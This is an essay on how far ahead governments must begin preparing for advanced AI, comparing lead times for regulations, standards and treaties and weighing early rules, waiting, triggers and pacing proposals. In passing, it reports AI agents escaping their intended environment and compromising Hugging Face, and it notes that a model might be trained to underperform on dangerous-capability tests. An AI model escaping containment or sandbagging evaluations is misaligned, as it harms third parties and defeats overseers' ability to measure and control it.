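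A single calculation also cannot cover every kind of preparation. Using the actual lead time of a similar task, rather than the one its planners promised, is one way to avoid both this problem and the need to choose a ratio.

| Preparation needed by the end of 2029 | Earlier case | Time it took | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish safety plans, once signed into law | California's 2025 law | 3 months | September 2029 |
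| Codes from an established regulator | Britain's online safety codes | 18 months | June 2028 |
| A new technical standard | First European AI standard | 41 months | July 2026 (passed) |
| A contested rule for many industries | Average US workplace safety rule | 93 months | March 2022 (passed) |
| A treaty in force | Median of seven well-known treaties | 8.3 years | September 2021 (passed) |

These times are rough guides, since each comes from one case or one field, and the treaty median includes an unfinished case. But the differences between them are much larger than any plausible error. Legislators who expect to need all five by the end of 2029 can leave a duty to publish safety plans until last, but negotiators would have to finish a treaty in about three years, faster than most of the seven treaty cases.

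## The dispute over how early to begin

It is already too late to start many AI preparations and finish them by 2027 or 2029, but people still disagree about what to do now. Some legal scholars want governments to write binding rules early and revise them often, while others would wait until the harms are clearer. A middle group would hire staff and create legal powers now but delay most of the rules. The heads of several AI companies want to slow the technology down, and some researchers expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

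### Early rules that can change

Gregory Mandel, an American law professor who has written on biotechnology and nanotechnology, argued that a technology's first years are the best time to design its oversight. He reasoned that opponents agree more easily then, because companies have not yet invested heavily in one way of working and nobody knows exactly who would gain or lose from a rule. He accepted that there are "inherent limitations" on how specific an early framework can be, so he proposed starting with general rules, collecting data on the risks, and revising the rules.

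*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends this approach as the default for new technologies. Agencies would review their rules at set intervals instead of waiting for a scandal. For extreme risks, it also recommends working through detailed scenarios in advance. It warns that companies may find ways around a rule, so agencies should try to prevent harm but also prepare to cope with some of it.

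Rules are often harder to change than Mandel's approach assumes. The first revision of the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA took two years, and the 1987 US rules on engineered plants are back in force after three attempts to replace them. But the NIH revised its guidelines much faster once they included a procedure for amendments. Mandel's approach therefore works best if legislators write such a procedure into the first version of the rules.

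The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI, looked for evidence on whether policymakers would manage without long preparation. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), the researcher Jonah Sinick compared past crises with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. A close precedent would be a threat that came at an unpredictable time, that the world had little experience of, and that required global coordination and careful work in advance. Policymakers would also have had strong personal reasons to prevent it, and failure would have been a global disaster.

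Of the cases Sinick examined in any detail, the 2008 financial crisis came closest. It hurt most businesses and many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. Senior officials appear to have ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and some of the risks were no agency's responsibility. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI successfully.

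MIRI drew no confident conclusion from so few cases, and Sinick's account of the crisis relied on a single book. Policymakers may have solved a global problem surprisingly fast when they protected the ozone layer, but Sinick had only begun to study that case. Even if policymakers are likely to handle AI badly, starting early helps only if they start on the right things.

### Waiting for better information

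Both sides agree that governments are slower than technology companies. Thierer (2022) quotes a 2016 speech on drones in which Michael Huerta, then head of the FAA, said that government moves at "the speed of government". But Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that when the gap between the two widens, it is often best to wait a while before trying to close it: "There is value in waiting to see where problems arise."

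Rinehart borrows the idea of a *real option* from finance. The option to build a factory next year is valuable to a company because the company can first find out whether anyone wants the product. Similarly, a regulator who has not yet acted can still choose the right rule.

Suppose a rule would cost 40 and prevent harm worth 100, but only if a suspected danger is real, and there is an even chance that it is. A regulator who acts at once can expect to gain

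0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10

A regulator who first finds out whether the danger is real pays the 40 only if it is. If p is the chance that the rule will still be ready in time, the expected gain from waiting is

0.5 × (100p − 40) = 50p − 20

If the rule is certain to be ready (p = 1), waiting is worth 30, three times as much as acting at once. If p falls below 0.6, acting at once is better.

The value of waiting therefore depends on how long rules take to make. US workplace safety rules take 93 months on average, so regulators have to start work on a typical one almost eight years before it is needed.

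Rinehart replies that governments already have strong tools. The US government has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Governments can use existing powers quickly, as Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT, but these powers cover only the purposes legislators had in mind. Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Detection needs trained evaluators and working tests, and both also take years to prepare.

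The other reason to wait is that early rules may fit the technology badly. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, argues that innovation depends on trial and error, which needs freedom from "unnecessarily prescriptive rules". It praises the Clinton administration for letting companies lead on the early internet. The consultancy Deloitte claims that harsh early laws on motor vehicles delayed the development of the car by decades, though high prices and bad roads also held cars back. A more recent example of poor fit is the European Union's AI Act, whose first draft had no chapter on general-purpose models.

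### Why work done later is better aimed

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related argument about research and advocacy in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem he called "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on one danger may learn that another was worse, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later.

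But Ord also described four kinds of work that are worth more when they come early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction. A mistake costs less if people correct it sooner.
- *Self-improvement* covers education, better organisation and political influence, which keep paying off for years.
- *Growth* means attracting more people and money. Ord guessed that an early hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
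- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew covered only a couple of years. There are longer examples in preparation for new technologies. The first European AI standard, for instance, took 41 months before anyone could train assessors to use it.

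Building a field of experts counts as growth. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a term Ord did not then understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. People who began training in 2016 can now help write rules for the AI of 2026, which nobody could have written well in 2016.

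In 2014 Ord relied on a survey that put human-level AI at about 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. His own median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims is now 2038, and he considers a range of 3 to 100 years likely. He therefore thinks there is much less time left for work to become better targeted. He also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the events are under way, when only "knee-jerk" responses remain.

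### Preparing without committing

A government can do much of the slow work before deciding what AI companies must do. It can hire and train evaluators, give a regulator legal powers it does not have to use, and require companies to report serious incidents. Ahern (2025), a law professor in Dublin, calls this kind of preparation "timely but not hasty". It would direct money and staff to a technology while the policy questions are still forming.

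These measures depend less on accurate predictions because they are useful however AI develops. An inspector who can test models for hacking ability can learn to test them for something else. Incident reports provide the information that Rinehart wants to wait for. Early notice of its new role also helped Ofcom finish Britain's main online safety codes on time.

Such preparations are also easy to undo, as the 2025 cuts to the US federal workforce showed. Politicians can treat preparation as a substitute for a decision, and skilled evaluators may leave for AI companies if they have nothing to enforce. Opponents of regulation worry instead that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them.

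### How a trigger works

One way to avoid endless preparation is to set a *trigger*, a test result or event that automatically brings a rule into force. Legislators have to decide in advance what to measure, what result counts, who measures it, and what companies must do next.

For example, a parliament might decide in 2027 that once a model can break into a standard test network without help, its developer may not release it until an inspector approves the safeguards. Until a model could do this, companies would pay only for the tests. When one did, officials would not have to start drafting a law, because parliament would have debated and passed one years earlier.

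Even so, the duty could start up to nine months after the first dangerous model appears if officials test the leading models every six months, take a month to confirm a result and give companies two months' notice.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can easily work out that number, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, especially as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is more relevant, but the tests take longer to build, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

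A rule that depends on a test cannot take effect until the test is ready. Ofcom, for example, still cannot require companies to scan for child abuse material because the accuracy standards for the scanning tools are not yet in place.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the reverse, with the AI Act's high-risk duties beginning some months after it confirmed that standards were available. Under this approach, if the experts writing the standards are late, companies' duties are delayed too, so opponents of the rule gain from slow work. The Commission therefore included a latest start date, and legislators then replaced the trigger with fixed dates.

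A law can also specify what happens if a required test does not exist yet. If developers had to hold back their most capable models until the test existed, they would have a strong reason to help finish it. But the law would also hold back safe models.

US officials came close to using a trigger in 2026, although no law had set one. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials had found that it had abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The government acted within weeks, but companies had no published threshold they could use to predict when it would act.

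### Slowing the technology

Governments can also gain time by delaying the date by which they must be ready. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

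The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A company that paused would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the technology would arrive almost as soon.

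By September some company leaders wanted to slow down straight away. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress "will still seem fast".

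In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. The law would also limit the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

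Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed some of its own training.

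### What 60 to 90 days would buy

A single wait of two or three months is short compared with most preparations.

| Preparation | Time it took | Equivalent number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish safety plans, once signed | 3 months | 1 to 1.5 |
| Britain's main online safety codes | 18 months | 6 to 9 |
| First European AI standard | 41 months | 14 to 21 |
| Average US workplace safety rule | 93 months | 31 to 47 |

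The wait would apply to each much stronger model, so the delays would accumulate, but the total would be less than the sum of the waits because people and older models would continue the research in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the total effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland calls both figures highly uncertain.

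| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic will try voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

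Even the largest of these delays would not be enough for a typical late project to finish on time. A rule that takes 43 months when AI allows only 36 would be at least two months late with the delays, instead of seven. The delays would be more useful if the agency lengthened them, or if evaluators used them to find out what a new model can do.

Lifland considers the plan a step in the right direction but wants much more. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Many others want to go at least as far. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that over 50,000 people had signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence.

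### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei's November plan of being *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a small one, and a slower race benefits whichever company is ahead.

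In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that developers are responsible for making their products safe and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants to discipline companies through product liability, not government approval. The European Union's strict liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful before detailed rules exist, but it offers little protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

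Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Parts of the plan do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The waiting period applies to companies with the most capable models, so it would burden Anthropic before it burdened a small rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking to protect itself would usually want the opposite on both points. The risk of capture is greater in the details, such as which models count as much more capable and who pays the evaluators.

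Industry support can also save time, as it did for the US aviation law of 1926.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want AI developers to restrain themselves often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which was also on MIRI's list of cases to study. In 2017 AI researchers met there and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that leaders of AI labs supported the principles, as did researchers who doubt that AI threatens human survival.

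Company leaders were more cautious about statements that would stop work than about the principles, which did not. Apart from Elon Musk, none of them signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. All the major company leaders signed a later statement that AI could cause human extinction, but it called for no restrictions. By October 2025 none had signed the call for a moratorium on superintelligence. The appeals of 2026 are therefore a real change, although the July letter asked only for the means to slow down.

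In 1974, biologists stopped their riskiest experiments and then asked for rules. The pause lasted seven months, until they agreed on terms, which was more than twice the longest wait in Amodei's opening proposal. The NIH could enforce its guidelines through its funding, whereas AI companies pay for their own research and compete with one another and with companies abroad. To have the same power over them, a government would have to control something they need, such as advanced chips.

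The 1975 Asilomar model was weakest for private companies, because the guidelines were never binding on them. A closer copy of it would suit publicly funded AI research better than the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Counting on slow adoption

The effects of AI may arrive more slowly than its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect society to change at a pace set by "the speed of human and organizational change". For example, a model that designs medicines quickly does not shorten the years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor argued similarly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 that AI spreads through safety-critical fields decades after its invention.

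The slow spread of electricity through factories supports Kapoor and colleagues. If AI changes employment or medicine at a similar speed, governments will have time to watch the effects and correct their rules. Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reform of institutions and more *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

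AI can cause some harms without being widely adopted. One person with a capable model could break into a hospital's computers, even if no hospital had ever bought an AI system. A model can also cause damage before its release. Axios reports that in August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For such harms, the date by which institutions need to be ready depends on when the ability first exists, not on how many people use it.

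Slow institutions make these harms worse, because an attacker has to adopt a new tool only once, while thousands of hospitals, banks and agencies each have to update their defences. Replacing old encryption has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they do not rely on keeping these models from attackers. That makes resilience more urgent and gives even someone who expects AI to spread slowly a strong reason to begin early.

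### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether a clear warning will come in time. Rinehart's approach depends on one, and Ord doubts that it will come. The events of 2026 partly support both. Officials noticed dangerous abilities and restricted models within weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its development after its agents escaped. But Congress had still not passed a general law on advanced AI by December, so warnings led to quick action only where someone already had the power to act.

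Lifland also disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how far AI can automate AI research, which affects how soon the danger could arrive. Kapoor and colleagues note that most tests of this ability use tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly. In their own first trials, AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended problems, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with newer models, so the disagreement may shrink.

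AI might also speed up rulemaking itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the largest AI companies. If AI could also do most of the work of writing regulations, past lead times would exaggerate how early governments have to start.

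The saving depends on how much of the work AI can do:

new time = old time × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here, s is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part. If AI did a third of the work on an average US workplace safety rule ten times faster, the rule would take 65 months instead of 93. If that third took no time at all, the rule would still take 62 months, because the other two-thirds would be unchanged.

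AI could plausibly summarise research, draft text and sort public comments. People spend much of the remaining time deciding and negotiating, as in the White House's long review of the final drone rule. AI could also add to agencies' work by letting companies and campaigners send them far more comments.

Direct measurements of AI's effect on rulemaking are scarce, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of work. AI's gains in customer support are a poor guide, because writing a rule for a new technology is more like the open-ended research at which AI agents failed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

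A rule drafted faster also has to hold up in court, and the US workplace safety agency's quickest rule did not. AI would help most if it sped up the collection of the evidence judges expect, but for workplace rules, people still have to visit factories to collect it.
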